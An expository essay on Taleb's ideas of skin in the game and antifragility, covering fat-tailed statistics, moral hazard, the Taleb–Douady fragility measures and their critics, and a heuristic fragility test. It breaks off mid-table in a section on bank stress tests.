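# Skin in the game and antifragility as protection against rare, high-impact events

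## Rare events, hidden losses and the two rules

Skin in the game and antifragility are two rules of thumb for limiting the damage from tail events, which are rare outcomes far from the ordinary range, here mostly large losses. Under skin in the game, anyone whose decisions can harm others should share the harm. Under antifragility, people should prefer things that gain from disorder, or at least withstand it. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who became professor of risk engineering at New York University, gave both rules their current form. He means them for situations in which nobody can work out how likely a disaster is, and banking crises are the usual example.

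The argument for the rules is that past results reveal little about the worst that can happen, and that the person who takes a risk is often not the one who bears the loss.

### Fat tails and slow averages

If the heights of two strangers add up to an extraordinary 4.1 metres, the most likely explanation is that both are about 2.05 metres tall. If two strangers own $36 million between them, it is far more likely that one owns about $35,999,000 and the other about $1,000 than that they own equal amounts. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, uses these examples to distinguish two kinds of quantity. Height is thin-tailed, so no single person can shift the average of a large group by much. Wealth is fat-tailed, so a few extreme observations dominate the total.

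The difference lies in how fast extremes become improbable. In Taleb's stylised example, one person in 62.5 has more than $1 million, one in 250 more than $2 million, one in 1,000 more than $4 million and one in 4,000 more than $8 million. Each doubling of the threshold divides the share by four, however high the threshold already is. On a bell curve, by contrast, the chance of landing more than three standard deviations above the average is 0.00135 and the chance of landing more than six above it is about one in a billion, so doubling the distance divides the probability by more than a million. Statisticians call the wealth pattern a power law and write it, for large $x$, as

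$$P(X > x) \propto x^{-\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the tail exponent. Doubling $x$ divides the probability by $2^{\alpha}$, which makes $\alpha$ equal to 2 in the wealth example. The lower the exponent, the fatter the tail.

Fat tails spoil the usual way of learning from experience. By the law of large numbers, the average of a growing sample settles towards the true average. The theorem still holds for a fat-tailed quantity, provided that it has a finite average, but the settling can take absurdly long. Taleb calculates how many observations one needs for a sample average as reliable as the average of 30 observations from a bell curve:

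| Type of quantity | Observations needed |
|---|---|
| Bell curve | 30 |
| Tail exponent 3/2 | 567 |
| Tail exponent 5/4 | 574,634 |
| The "80/20" pattern, in which a fifth of the people own four fifths of the wealth | about 100 billion |

The spread in that table matters as much as its last row. A few hundred observations is an ordinary research sample, while 100 billion is more than the number of people alive. The tail exponent determines which row describes the losses of a bank or an insurer, and a short record may not contain the extreme events needed to estimate it.

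The errors also tend to go in one direction. If losses follow the 80/20 pattern, more than 90 percent of observations are better than the true average. A hypothetical contract might earn $1 in a normal year and lose $200 in a bad one, with one bad year in a hundred on average. Its holder would lose about $1 a year over the long run, yet have a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a loss. Such a contract carries hidden tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss that does not show in past results.

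Financial prices behave in roughly this way. Taleb took some 55 years of data on the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, and raised every price change to the fourth power, a standard way to measure how extreme the largest changes are. The single largest change made up about 80 percent of the sum, compared with less than 1 percent for a bell curve over the same span. For silver, one observation in 46 years made up 94 percent, so an analyst without it would have had a very different picture of the risk.

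We can therefore learn more from a single shock than from decades of calm. One very large move is enough to rule out thin tails, while a quiet period of any length cannot rule out fat ones. Taleb gives the example of a levee built to withstand the worst flood on record. That flood had exceeded the previous record, so the builders already had evidence that records get broken. With fat tails, the next flood to set a record may be much larger than the last.

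Calculating the probability from a formula does not avoid the difficulty, because the answer depends on the assumed curve. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with two Nobel laureates in economics among its partners, collapsed in 1998. Taleb recalls hearing partners excuse the loss as a "10 sigma" event, meaning ten standard deviations from the average. On a bell curve, the chance of such an event is about 1 in $10^{23}$. On a power law with an exponent of 2 and the same scale, it is 1 in 203. Even someone who had been 99.9999 percent sure of the bell curve beforehand ought to abandon it after such a loss.

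Taleb's own work shows that "nobody can estimate the probability" is too strong a claim. If there is good reason to believe that a quantity follows a power law, one can often estimate its exponent with modest error and use that to estimate the true average, which works much better than averaging the recorded values. Taleb and the statistician Pasquale Cirillo did this for the casualties of past wars and obtained averages 3.3 to 3.8 times as high as the recorded ones. The method needs a trustworthy assumption about the shape of the distribution, and it doesn't predict when an event will happen. The sceptical claim is strongest where data are few and the process that generates them may have changed, as in much of finance.

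### When one person decides and another pays

The principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who has different interests and usually better information. Shareholders and the manager they employ are the standard example. Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk, or less care, when somebody else will bear part of the loss. A driver whose insurer pays for every dent, for example, has less reason to park carefully.

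Limited liability means that an owner can lose no more than they invested. Suppose a firm has $10 million from its owners and $90 million from lenders. If a venture gains $40 million, the owners keep what remains after interest. If it loses $40 million, the owners lose their $10 million and the lenders lose the other $30 million. Limited liability encourages investment, since few people would buy shares if a failed company could cost them their house, but it also makes a gamble more attractive to owners than it is to everyone involved as a group.

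Taleb and Sandis (2013) argue in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* that economists, despite decades of work on incentives, had neglected the combination of bad incentives with fat tails. In an ordinary principal-agent problem, the principal can eventually detect a careless agent from results. When the danger sits in a tail event, results may look excellent for years. The agent may be no better than the principal at judging how likely a disaster is, but knows which disasters will fall on other people. A manager who collects a bonus in good years and repays nothing in bad ones therefore gains by choosing small, steady profits that carry the risk of a rare, huge loss. In a November 2011 newspaper article reported by ThinkAdvisor (2011), Taleb called bankers' bonuses "particularly dangerous" for this reason.

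### Why use a rule of thumb

If the probability cannot be estimated, an obvious alternative is a heuristic, a rule that does not need it. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* gives the psychologists Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier's definition of a heuristic as "a strategy that ignores part of the information" so that people can decide faster and with little loss of accuracy. One well-studied example is the recognition heuristic, which is to pick whichever of two options you have heard of.

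Ignoring information can make a decision more accurate, though sometimes it is only a second-best choice for people in a hurry. Volz and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Cognitive Processes in Decisions Under Risk are not the Same*, distinguish risk, where the person deciding knows all the options, consequences and probabilities, from uncertainty, where some of these are unknown or unknowable. Calculation works better under risk, as in a lottery, but they argue that simple heuristics are often more accurate under uncertainty. The usual explanation, which *Eristic reasoning* also gives, is that a complicated model has to estimate many quantities from limited data and fits chance patterns along with real ones, while a rule that uses one or two variables has fewer quantities to misestimate. Aikman, Galesic and colleagues found in *Taking Uncertainty Seriously* that simple methods can sometimes outperform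 complex ones at setting the capital a bank must hold, especially when there is little data to fit the models.

A heuristic does well only where it suits its surroundings, a condition that Gigerenzer's school itself stresses. *Why Humble Farmers May in Fact Grow Bigger Potatoes* contrasts that school with the older tradition of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which concentrates on the errors that mental shortcuts produce, such as neglect of sample size. Most of the evidence on heuristics also concerns simple ways of predicting or choosing, which limits how far it applies to the two rules discussed here. The accuracy of the recognition heuristic, for example, lends little support to a requirement that decision-makers share losses, which needs separate evidence because it changes how people behave towards one another.

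### The two rules and their history

Taleb's *The Black Swan* (2007) made the problem famous. It defines a black swan as a rare event that has an extreme impact and seems predictable only afterwards. Its main practical advice is to stop trying to predict such events and to become robust against them by limiting the worst possible losses, so that variability matters little.

*Antifragile* (2012) goes further and considers things that benefit on average from variability, which harms fragile things. In *Antifragility*, a short essay for the website Edge, Taleb says the opposite of a parcel labelled "handle with care" is one marked "please mishandle", whose contents improve with rough treatment. Most people would suggest an unbreakable parcel instead. The exact definitions depend on the curvature of a payoff, that is, on whether a shock twice as large does more than twice the harm. In the summary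 of the book on his website, Taleb maintains that fragility is measurable where risk is not. Nobody may know when an earthquake will come, but an engineer can tell which of two buildings would suffer more. The rule that follows is to move away from the fragile and towards the antifragile.

The other rule is much older. Taleb and Sandis trace it to Hammurabi's code of about 3,800 years ago, which put a builder to death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner. A builder knows more than the client or an inspector about where the work is weak, and can hide a shortcut most easily in the foundation. Because the builder faced this penalty, the client did not need to know where the weaknesses were. Taleb and Sandis do not want to bring back the death penalty, and they note that ancient legal traditions allowed payment in place of punishment in kind. They also cite the Rhodian sea law,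 which they date to about 800 BC, under which all parties to a voyage shared its losses.

In Taleb and Sandis's version of the rule, anyone whose actions might harm others must also risk some harm. A cook should taste the food, a helicopter mechanic should be ready to fly in the machines he repairs, and a hedge fund manager should invest heavily in the fund. The rule has common-sense limits, so the maker of a cancer drug need not take it when healthy. Loss of reputation counts as harm, so the rule matters mainly where people can escape blame or where the gains outweigh the disgrace. Taleb and Sandis think the rule is necessary for safety but perhaps not sufficient.

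They also present it as an agreement between willing people, such as "I buy your goods if you use them", that needs no more state enforcement than an ordinary sale. This is hard to reconcile with their calling the rule mandatory. Bystanders who would pay for a bank's collapse have signed no contract with its managers, and for banks Taleb does turn to state regulation, though in a simpler form. Taleb (2011), in *End the Big Bonuses for Bankers*, would replace thousands of pages of regulation with one principle, "Bonuses and bailouts should never mix".

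Sandis and Taleb circulated a draft of their paper in July 2013 as *Skin in the Game as a Required Heuristic for Acting Under Uncertainty*. The final version appeared in the *Review of Behavioral Economics* in January 2014. In his book *Skin in the Game* (2018), Taleb extended the claim from disasters to fairness and commerce in general.

Taleb and Sandis connect the two rules in two ways. First, they describe bad incentives as a transfer of fragility. An executive with a bonus and no penalty gains from volatility and is therefore antifragile, but only because shareholders or taxpayers have taken on the losses and become more fragile. Second, they state at the end of the paper that the skin-in-the-game rule follows "directly from the principle of antifragility". The first point is better, and it raises a problem for the second. If antifragility were the only goal, the executive's position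 would be ideal. Condemning it requires another premise, either the moral one that nobody may become antifragile at others' expense or a decision to judge whole systems instead of individuals. Taleb and Sandis appear to rely on both. They write of a system that benefits from uncertainty, and they say in a footnote that antifragility is valuable for its effects and not as an end in itself.

Moersch (2014), who summarised the paper for the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, thought that consistent use of the rule would probably make markets more stable. The paper supports this prediction about behaviour with a model and examples but does not test it. Whether the two rules protect anyone depends on whether people can recognise fragility without knowing the probabilities, and on whether people who share losses avoid hidden tail risk or merely suffer the losses along with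 everyone else. The history of banks whose owners and managers had more or less to lose offers some evidence on the second question. It also bears on the harder question of whether sharing losses is necessary at all, when limiting their size might give the same protection.

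## Fragile, robust and antifragile

### The coffee cup

A coffee cup can take thousands of small knocks from spoons, saucers and the desk it stands on without damage, but one fall onto a stone floor destroys it. Taleb and Douady (2012) build their account of fragility on this contrast in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*. If harm were proportional to the force of a shock, a thousand taps would do as much damage as one blow a thousand times as hard, and the cup would have broken long ago. Small shocks must therefore do far less harm, relative to their force, than large ones.

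In symbols, let $\Pi(z)$ be the effect of a stress of size $z$, with harm counted as a negative number, and let $Z^*$ be the stress at which the cup breaks. Then for any $n > 1$

$$\Pi(nz) < n\,\Pi(z) \quad \text{as long as } nz < Z^*$$

If a stress of 1 has an effect of −1 on something fragile, a stress of 10 has an effect worse than −10. On a graph, the effect curves downwards ever more steeply, so the payoff is concave. As Taleb and West (2022) point out in *Working With Convex Responses*, the same curve bends upwards if damage is plotted as a positive number, so some authors call a fragile response convex. Here, losses are plotted as negative numbers.

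The argument depends on small shocks being far more common than large ones. Taleb and Douady count close to 8,000 earthquakes a day below magnitude 2, about 3 million a year, and if these did any noticeable harm, no building would be standing. In financial markets, moves of 0.1 percent are at least ten thousand times as common as moves of 10 percent. They also apply the argument to people. If harm were proportional to height, some 9,000 one-millimetre jumps would do as much damage as a fall from thirty feet, and a person would die after a few hours of pacing around the living room.

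The living room example proves less than the cup example, because a cup cannot mend itself and any damage it takes must add up. A body heals, so it might survive any number of small injuries even if each did its full proportionate harm. The argument also applies only up to the breaking point, because a broken cup has nothing more to lose and its payoff stays flat from then on. For things that do not heal, the argument does establish that surviving many small shocks is a sign of being disproportionately vulnerable to some larger one.

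### Measuring fragility

Economists usually derive risk from people's dislike of it. Taleb and Douady wanted a measure that also works for cups and bridges, which dislike nothing. They start with an outcome $X$, where higher is better, a central reference value $\Omega$, and a probability density $f$ whose spread can vary. The lower semi-deviation is

$$s^- = \int_{-\infty}^{\Omega} (\Omega - x)\, f(x)\, dx$$

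This is the average distance by which outcomes fall below the centre, counting every outcome above the centre as zero. They prefer it to the standard deviation because the standard deviation uses squared distances, which may have no finite average for a fat-tailed quantity.

Next they choose a threshold $K$ well below the centre, such as the stress that breaks the cup or the loss that bankrupts the bank. The tail shortfall is the part of the same average that comes from outcomes worse than $K$:

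$$\xi(K) = \int_{-\infty}^{K} (\Omega - x)\, f(x)\, dx$$

It combines the chance of crossing the threshold with the size of the loss beyond it. Fragility at $K$ is the rate at which this shortfall grows as the spread grows:

$$V(K) = \frac{\partial \xi(K)}{\partial s^-}$$

A high value means that a small increase in variability greatly increases the extreme loss. Anyone who slightly underestimates the variability will therefore badly underestimate the extreme loss.

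Often the variability belongs to something outside the object, such as the earthquakes that shake a house. Taleb and Douady then speak of inherited fragility, and measure how the object's shortfall responds to the lower semi-deviation of the outside shocks. Suppose that shocks follow a bell curve with centre 0 and standard deviation 1, and that only bad shocks larger than 2 matter. Now let the standard deviation rise to 1.25, which raises $s^-$ from 0.40 to 0.50. Three objects with different responses fare as follows:

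| Loss from a bad shock of size $z$ | Shortfall before | Shortfall after | Rise in shortfall per unit rise in $s^-$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 0.054 | 0.139 | 0.85 |
| $z + z^2$ | 0.185 | 0.502 | 3.18 |
| $z$, but never more than 1 | 0.023 | 0.055 | 0.32 |

The object with the squared term loses three times as much from a shock of 2 as the object with the straight-line response, but its shortfall grows nearly four times as fast. The cap keeps the growth in shortfall small even though severe shocks have become more than twice as likely.

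Fragility is always relative to a particular threshold $K$. The plaster in a timber house may crack in tremors that leave a brick house undamaged, yet the timber house may stay standing in an earthquake that brings the brick house down. The timber house is then more fragile than the brick house at a low threshold and less fragile at a high one.

Robustness is an upper limit on fragility. A thing is $b$-robust beyond $K$ if $V(K') \le b$ for every threshold $K'$ at or below $K$. Checking only $K$ could miss a danger just below it. The number $b$ is a tolerance, and Taleb and Douady concede that what counts as negligible is subjective. Their measure of fragility requires no information about anyone's preferences, but whether something counts as robust still depends on someone's choice of $K$ and $b$.

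Antifragility takes two conditions, because it is not simply fragility with the sign reversed. For the favourable side, let $s^+$ be the upper semi-deviation, the average distance by which outcomes exceed the centre. For a band of good outcomes between $L$ and $H$, define

$$\xi^+(L,H) = \int_{L}^{H} (x - \Omega)\, f(x)\, dx, \qquad W = \frac{\partial \xi^+}{\partial s^+}$$

A payoff $Y$ that depends on an outside variable $X$ is antifragile over that band if

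1. it is $b$-robust below $\Omega$, and
2. $W_X(Y) \ge a\,W(X)$, where $W_X(Y)$ measures how the gains in $Y$ respond to the spread of $X$, and $a$ is the upper semi-deviation of $Y$ divided by that of $X$.

Extreme losses must barely grow when the world becomes more variable, while gains must grow at least as fast as they would under a straight-line response.

Taken literally, these conditions are too broad. For a bell curve, $V$ never exceeds about 1.21, so an ordinary straight-line exposure is $b$-robust with $b = 1.3$, and it meets the condition on gains exactly. To be selective, the definition must require a small $b$ and gains that grow strictly faster than a straight line's.

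### Why a concave response produces fragility

Taleb and Douady then prove a theorem connecting fragility to the shape of the payoff. Let $Y = \varphi(X)$, where $\varphi$ rises throughout the region below the centre and leaves the centre where it was. Then $Y$ is more fragile than $X$, at corresponding thresholds, exactly when

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\Omega} H(x)\, \varphi''(x)\, dx < 0$$

The second derivative $\varphi''$ is negative wherever the payoff is concave. $H$ is a weight that depends on the threshold and on how the distribution spreads out. If the threshold is far enough below the centre (at least 1.585 standard deviations on a bell curve), $H$ is positive across the whole tail and some way back towards the centre. A payoff that is concave over that stretch and linear elsewhere is therefore more fragile than the shocks that drive it.

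This happens because a wider spread moves probability outwards into the tail. A concave payoff is steepest there, so each extra unit of shock adds more loss than it would nearer the centre.

The theorem is narrower than the slogan "concave means fragile", because $H$ turns negative close to the centre, and concavity there *lowers* the measured fragility of the tail. The theorem also measures each object against its own lower semi-deviation, so losing twice as much from every shock does not by itself make an object more fragile. For a very small rise in spread, the object with the squared term in the table scores 0.69 on that scale, and the one with the straight-line response scores 0.68. The scores are close because the squared term bends the payoff everywhere, and the bend near the centre nearly cancels the effect of the bend in the tail. Taleb and Douady's summary, that inherited fragility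 is equivalent to concavity on the loss side, does not make this clear.

The result is useful in practice because someone who does not know the distribution can detect fragility from the shape of the payoff in the tail, if they can examine that part of the payoff.

Combining the shapes of the loss side and the gain side gives four kinds of payoff, in a classification that Taleb and Douady describe as exhaustive:

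| Shape of the payoff | Large losses | Large gains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concave for losses, convex for gains | Fat tail | Fat tail | Fragile |
| Concave throughout | Fat tail | Thin tail | Fragile |
| Convex for losses, concave for gains | Thin tail | Thin tail | Robust |
| Convex throughout | Thin tail | Fat tail | Antifragile |

A trader who sells insurance against crashes and spends the premiums on lottery-like bets belongs in the top row. The chance of a fortune does not change this because, in Taleb and West's words, "to do well one must first survive". The robust payoff is S-shaped, like the response to a drug that does nothing below one dose and reaches its full effect above a higher one. Because this payoff has a floor and a ceiling, its outcomes have thinner tails than the shocks that cause them.

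The table has no row for linear payoffs, and many real payoffs change curvature more than once. Taleb and West note that most payoffs in finance are convex over some range and then become linear or concave. Such a payoff can be classified differently over each range.

### Robust, resilient, adaptive and merely convex

A town on a river is robust if its wall keeps the water out whether the river rises by one metre or three. It is resilient if the water gets in but the shops reopen within a month, and adaptive if the residents move the school to higher ground. None of this makes the town antifragile. A local firm that pumps out cellars might be antifragile if its pumps cost little to keep in a dry year and it earns more from one great flood than from two moderate ones.

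The concept of resilience already allows for a system to end up better off after a shock. In *Dynamical Diagnosis and Solutions for Resilient Natural and Social Systems* (2012), Kovalenko and Sornette, two risk researchers at ETH Zurich, describe a system's response to a shock with four numbers: the fraction of its former capacity left at the worst moment, the time it takes to get there, the fraction it eventually regains, and the time that takes. A factory that falls to 60 percent of its capacity in a week and reaches 110 percent six months later has regained a fraction of 1.1. Simon Fraser University's *Fragile to Antifragile* reserves "antifragile" for systems that learn from a shock and grow stronger, which would include the factory.

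Software researchers have made this learning version precise. *RESMETRIC* (2025), a tool for analysing how systems respond to disruption, measures resilience after each of a series of disruptions. A system scores 0 if its resilience falls every time and at least 1 if it rises every time, with faster improvement earning a higher score. This property differs from Taleb and Douady's, and a system can have one without the other. The holder of a financial option (a contract that pays out if a price moves far enough) may pass their test while learning nothing from one year to the next. A hospital that handles each epidemic better than the last passes the learning test, but it is still fragile in their sense if an epidemic twice as large does four times the harm. The difference is important for tail events because a system can learn only from shocks it survives, and rare disasters provide few chances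 to learn.

"Adaptive" describes a means, while "robust" and "resilient" describe results. *Antifragile perimeter control* (2024), a study of traffic management, defines adaptiveness as a system's capacity to change its own characteristics to keep working in different surroundings, and equates it with what Taleb calls proto-antifragility. *Antifragility as a complex system's response to perturbations, volatility, and time* (Axenie, López-Corona and colleagues, 2023) places adaptiveness on a single scale that runs from fragile through adaptive, resilient and robust to antifragile. This seems wrong, since a system can adapt well or badly and so end up anywhere on the scale.

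Convexity alone is also not enough to protect against disasters, where a limit on losses matters most. Suppose an investor holds $100 of shares together with options that pay out if the shares rise by more than 10 percent. The payoff is convex and rises on average with volatility, but if the shares lose 60 percent, the investor still loses $60. When Taleb coined "antifragility" in his essay for Edge, he required only that a thing benefit from variability on average, which this investor does. Taleb and West require both convexity and a limit on the left tail (large losses), and they add that these hold only over a certain range and for a single source of variation.

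### Four hard cases

Taleb and Douady use an insured house as an example of robustness. Its owner loses at most the deductible, the part of a claim that the policy leaves unpaid, so changes in the probability of larger losses don't affect the owner. They assume that the insurer's own risk is not a source of variation. Kovalenko and Sornette describe what happened when a similar assumption failed. Before 2008, investment banks protected themselves against losses on American mortgage securities by buying credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a debt goes bad. The insurer AIG was by far the largest seller. When the housing market fell, AIG did not have the capital to pay, and the US government rescued it. Similarly, an insured house is robust to a fire or to an earthquake that damages one street, but it is no better off than an uninsured house in an earthquake that bankrupts the insurer.

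A bet with a capped stake is also robust by their definition, because no outcome is worse than losing the stake. Whether it is antifragile depends on the winnings. A ticket with a fixed prize is merely robust because its gains are capped too, while a small share in a company whose value could multiply many times over may be antifragile. Either kind of bet may still not be worth making. A ticket that costs $10 and pays out $4 on average loses money on average, however much it gains from variability. The cap also applies to each bet separately, so somebody who buys a thousand $10 tickets has put $10,000 at risk.

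Kovalenko and Sornette take the same point to an extreme with the example of a beggar, who has nothing to lose and so, if he survives, can only gain from change. Few people would trade places with him, which shows that antifragility describes how a position responds to variability, not how good the position is to begin with.

On his website, Fooled by Randomness, Taleb uses the wasting of muscles during a month in bed as evidence that complex systems weaken without stressors. Kovalenko and Sornette accept such facts, and mention the bone and muscle that astronauts lose in weightlessness, but they see load as a normal input for muscles, which evolved under it. They find it "almost a tautology" that a system suffers when one of its main inputs disappears.

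Muscle growth under load shows only that the response rises with load. Convexity is a claim about *variation* in load when the total stays the same, so the right comparison is between an even training programme and one that alternates heavy sessions with rest. Taleb and West report similar evidence for lungs. Studies of patients on ventilators found that continuous high pressure raised mortality, while occasional spikes of pressure could help to reopen collapsed air sacs. Even a muscle that benefits from variation is antifragile only over a moderate range of loads, because it tears when the load is high enough.

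The last case is a population that evolves while its members die. Taleb and Douady call natural selection particularly antifragile because a more volatile environment raises the survival rate of robust species and eliminates those that depend on specific conditions. Taleb and West reprint the passage with one change, referring to the *relative* survival rate. The correction matters because violent swings in climate may kill members of every species and still leave the hardy ones with a larger share of the survivors. Axenie and colleagues also observe that individuals may die while the population evolves towards higher fitness. The number of living members then falls while the average hardiness of the survivors rises. The limit on losses fails if one shock can kill everybody. The asteroid that many scientists blame for the end of the dinosaurs opened the way for mammals, but no dinosaur population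 evolved towards higher fitness because of it.

### Is it a new idea or a new word?

*Nassim Nicholas Taleb to prevail in an uncertain world get convex* (2013), a review of *Antifragile* in Advisor Perspectives, says that Taleb renamed convexity because he thought the older term would not resonate with readers outside the investment profession. Taleb and West partly support this account, writing that people intuitively know many things benefit from volatility but that only quantitative finance had names for the property. Antifragility can be defended as more than a new name because it includes a limit on losses, which ordinary convexity lacks.

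Taleb has not always kept to that defence. In *'Antifragility' as a mathematical idea*, a 2013 letter to *Nature* answering a critical review by Michael Shermer, he calls antifragility the opposite of fragility, a convex response that brings more benefit than harm, and does not mention the limit. He also insists that the relation between convexity and sensitivity to disorder is mathematical and does not depend on data. He is right about the theorem, but people still have to observe a given muscle, firm or city to find out whether its response is convex.

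Kovalenko and Sornette object that the older theory of adaptive systems, which develop together with the stresses around them, already covers whatever is sound in the idea of antifragility. The Norwegian risk analyst Terje Aven is more favourable. His paper *The Concept of Antifragility and its Implications* (2015) compares antifragility with the common principles of risk management and concludes that it makes an important contribution by drawing attention to how risk and performance develop over time and to the need for some variation and risk now to perform well later.

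Aven's defence fits the book better than it fits the mathematics. Taleb and Douady's formulas contain a fixed payoff and a distribution but not time, and the merit Aven finds is closer to the learning version of antifragility. The word therefore covers two ideas, a convex payoff with limited losses and improvement through experience, each of which already had a name. Joining them contributed to public discussion, but evidence that people or organisations learn from setbacks does not show that they are safe from extreme ones.

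### Over what range, and for whom?

Kovalenko and Sornette conclude that antifragility "does not exist". In their view, people can design strategies that profit from particular kinds of variability, but every such strategy is vulnerable to some other kind. Their best example is portfolio insurance, a 1980s technique that imitated a put option, which gives its holder the right to sell at a fixed price. Instead of buying the option, the investor sold shares step by step as prices fell. This protected investors only while relatively few of them did it. By October 1987, they report, more than a third of American institutional investors were using the method, and when prices began to slip, all of them had to sell, which drove prices down further.

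This criticism goes too far when applied to the formal definition, since Taleb and Douady limit antifragility to a band of outcomes and a given source of variation. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda for managing city infrastructure, explicitly limits claims of antifragility to a stated interval and a stated class of shocks, outside which a system may be "merely robust, resilient or neither". *Beyond Resilience* (2026), on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, adds that the same arrangement may be antifragile to one family of disturbances and fragile to another. It also requires a measured improvement from before the shock to after it, so convexity alone would not be enough.

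The criticism does apply to the broader claim on Taleb's website, which suggests that all natural and complex systems that have survived are antifragile. Under the coffee-cup argument, however, surviving small shocks is a sign of vulnerability to large ones. The restriction to a range is also the biggest problem for tail events, which the rule is supposed to help with. These events by nature fall outside the range in which anyone has observed the system, so a convex response to ordinary shocks gives little assurance about them. A floor under losses protects against shocks of any size, as long as whoever provides the floor can pay.

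Whether variation helps can also depend on whose gains are counted. Sontag (2024), in *A concept of antifragility for dynamical systems*, studies tumour cells that grow at a rate $\rho(u)$ under a constant drug dose $u$. Suppose the rate is 0.2 a week without the drug and −0.4 at full dose. Alternating the two for equal times gives an average rate of −0.1, which leaves 37 percent of the cells after ten weeks. A constant half dose uses the same amount of drug. If its rate is −0.2, $\rho$ is convex and only 14 percent of the cells remain, so variation helps the tumour and the patient does better on the steady dose. If its rate is +0.05, $\rho$ is concave and the tumour grows to 165 percent of its original size, so variation helps the patient.

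Sontag therefore defines antifragility twice, as a convex rate for a party that wants growth and as a concave rate for a party that wants to prevent it. He proves that the comparison also holds over long periods for a large class of systems in which several cell types turn into one another. His definition sets no limit on extreme losses, so it covers when variation is beneficial on average but not protection from disaster. Axenie and colleagues make the related point that researchers must settle a system's objectives first, because different performance measures can lead to different conclusions about the same one.

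The issue is sharpest in economics. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theory of why capitalism persists, models the economy as a collection of firms with limited liability and proves that the economy as a whole gains from volatility that destroys individual firms. The proof relies on each owner's claim being convex, meaning that it can rise without limit but cannot fall below zero. If the earlier firm, with $10 million from its owners and $90 million from lenders, faces an even chance of gaining or losing $40 million, its owners end with either $50 million or nothing, ignoring interest. That is an average of $25 million, $15 million more than they put in. The lenders get back either $90 million or $60 million, an average of $75 million, so they lose $15 million on average and the firm as a whole gains nothing.

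*Crisis without Collapse* also points to a second mechanism that could benefit everyone, in which volatility shifts business from badly adapted firms to better ones. The convexity of the owners' claims is not evidence of that benefit. Calling an economy of such firms antifragile because of that convexity ignores its creditors.

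## Testing for fragility without knowing the probabilities

Fragility goes with a payoff that is concave far out on the loss side, so Taleb and Douady propose testing for that concavity by making a stress slightly milder and slightly worse and comparing how much the payoff changes in each case. In his letter to *Nature*, Taleb maintains that the test requires no history or statistics for the item, only a way to tell whether the harm accelerates as the stress increases.

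### How the test works

1. Choose an outcome that matters, such as a government's budget balance, and a parameter $p$ that affects it, such as unemployment.
2. Compute the outcome $f(p)$ at the expected or assumed value of the parameter.
3. Compute it again at equal distances above and below, $p + \Delta$ and $p - \Delta$.
4. Compare the average of these two outcomes with the middle one:

$$S = \frac{f(p+\Delta) + f(p-\Delta)}{2} - f(p)$$

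If losses count as negative numbers, a negative $S$ means that an error in $p$ in one direction hurts more than an equal error in the other direction helps, so the position is fragile to such errors. An $S$ of zero indicates a straight-line response, and a positive $S$ indicates that the position gains from variation, at least between the points tried.

Taleb and Douady give the example of a government that expects unemployment to average 9 percent over the next three years and forecasts a deficit of 200 billion. Unemployment over such periods has varied by about one percentage point on average. The government's model gives a deficit of 75 billion if unemployment is 8 percent, which is 125 billion less than the forecast, and 550 billion if it is 10 percent, which is 350 billion more. The average of the two deficits is 312.5 billion, or 1.56 times the forecast.

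They treat 312.5 billion as the expected deficit. That is exact only if unemployment is equally likely to be 8 or 10 percent and can't be anything else. In most other cases it is a minimum. Suppose unemployment is as likely to end up above 9 percent as below it, with an average deviation of one point. The outcomes above 9 percent then average 10, and those below it average 8. If the deficit grows faster and faster as unemployment rises, the average deficit is at least 550 billion in the higher group and at least 75 billion in the lower one, which are the deficits at 10 and 8 percent. The expected deficit is therefore at least 312.5 billion, and the forecast of 200 billion is too low by at least 112.5 billion, even if the model gives the right deficit for every level of unemployment.

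Taleb and Douady divide the average by the middle value instead of subtracting. The ratio is awkward when the middle value is close to zero, as it would be for a government that expects a balanced budget. Its meaning also reverses when the middle value is a gain. The difference $S$ avoids both problems.

Before any of this, they ask the analyst to measure how much the outcome responds to each parameter. If the response is large and the risk assessment treats the parameter as a fixed number, the analyst can stop there and declare the risk badly mismeasured. The government in the example fails this check.

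The test works wherever someone can obtain the three outcomes. Taleb and Douady suggest raising an airport's traffic by 10 percent, then lowering it by 10 percent, and comparing the effects on travel time. If the extra traffic adds much more delay than the lighter traffic saves, the airport is running too close to capacity. *(Anti)Fragility and Convex Responses in Medicine* (2018) applies the same reasoning to doses and their effects.

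### Measuring with a faulty ruler

The method is attractive because it can work even when the model used for $f$ is wrong. A badly made tape measure gives the wrong height for a child, but if a parent uses the same tape every year, it still shows whether the child is growing. Likewise, a model that overstates every loss by half still gives the right sign for $S$.

This holds only for some kinds of error. A measuring tape with ten centimetres missing from the middle could make a child appear to grow suddenly, and a bank model that omits forced sales could make an accelerating loss look steady. *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks* (Taleb, Canetti and colleagues, 2012), a working paper Taleb wrote with four economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), gives the conditions in a footnote. The distribution of losses should have a single peak, the model's error should not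 change sign, and the differences between successive results should not bend first one way and then the other.

The analyst can also apply the test to a probability model. Suppose the true standard deviation of a bell curve is equally likely to be a quarter larger or a quarter smaller than the estimate. The chance of a result more than three estimated standard deviations below the average is 0.00135 under the original estimate, 0.0082 if the standard deviation is larger, and 0.00003 if it is smaller. The average of the last two figures is about three times the original. At six standard deviations, the average is about 400 times the original. The analyst can thus find the model's weakness in the tail without knowing the correct curve.

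### Value-at-risk and bank stress tests

Banks commonly summarise their risk with value-at-risk, the loss that a position should not exceed in, say, 95 percent of cases. It doesn't measure how large the losses could be in the other 5 percent. A position that loses $1 billion with a probability of 4 percent, and earns a little the rest of the time, has a value-at-risk of zero at the 95 percent level. Taleb and colleagues point out that when regulators set capital requirements this way, traders have a reason to choose such positions, which carry hidden tail risk.

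A stress test looks at the tail directly. The bank or its supervisor calculates the losses in a severe scenario and checks whether enough capital would remain. Most such tests use only one or two scenarios, and the public often hears only whether the bank passed. Suppose that two banks would each lose $4 billion if share prices fell by 15 percent. Taleb and Douady would have both recalculate for falls of 10 and 20 percent:

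| | Loss at 10% | Loss at 15% | Loss at 20% | Average of outer two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
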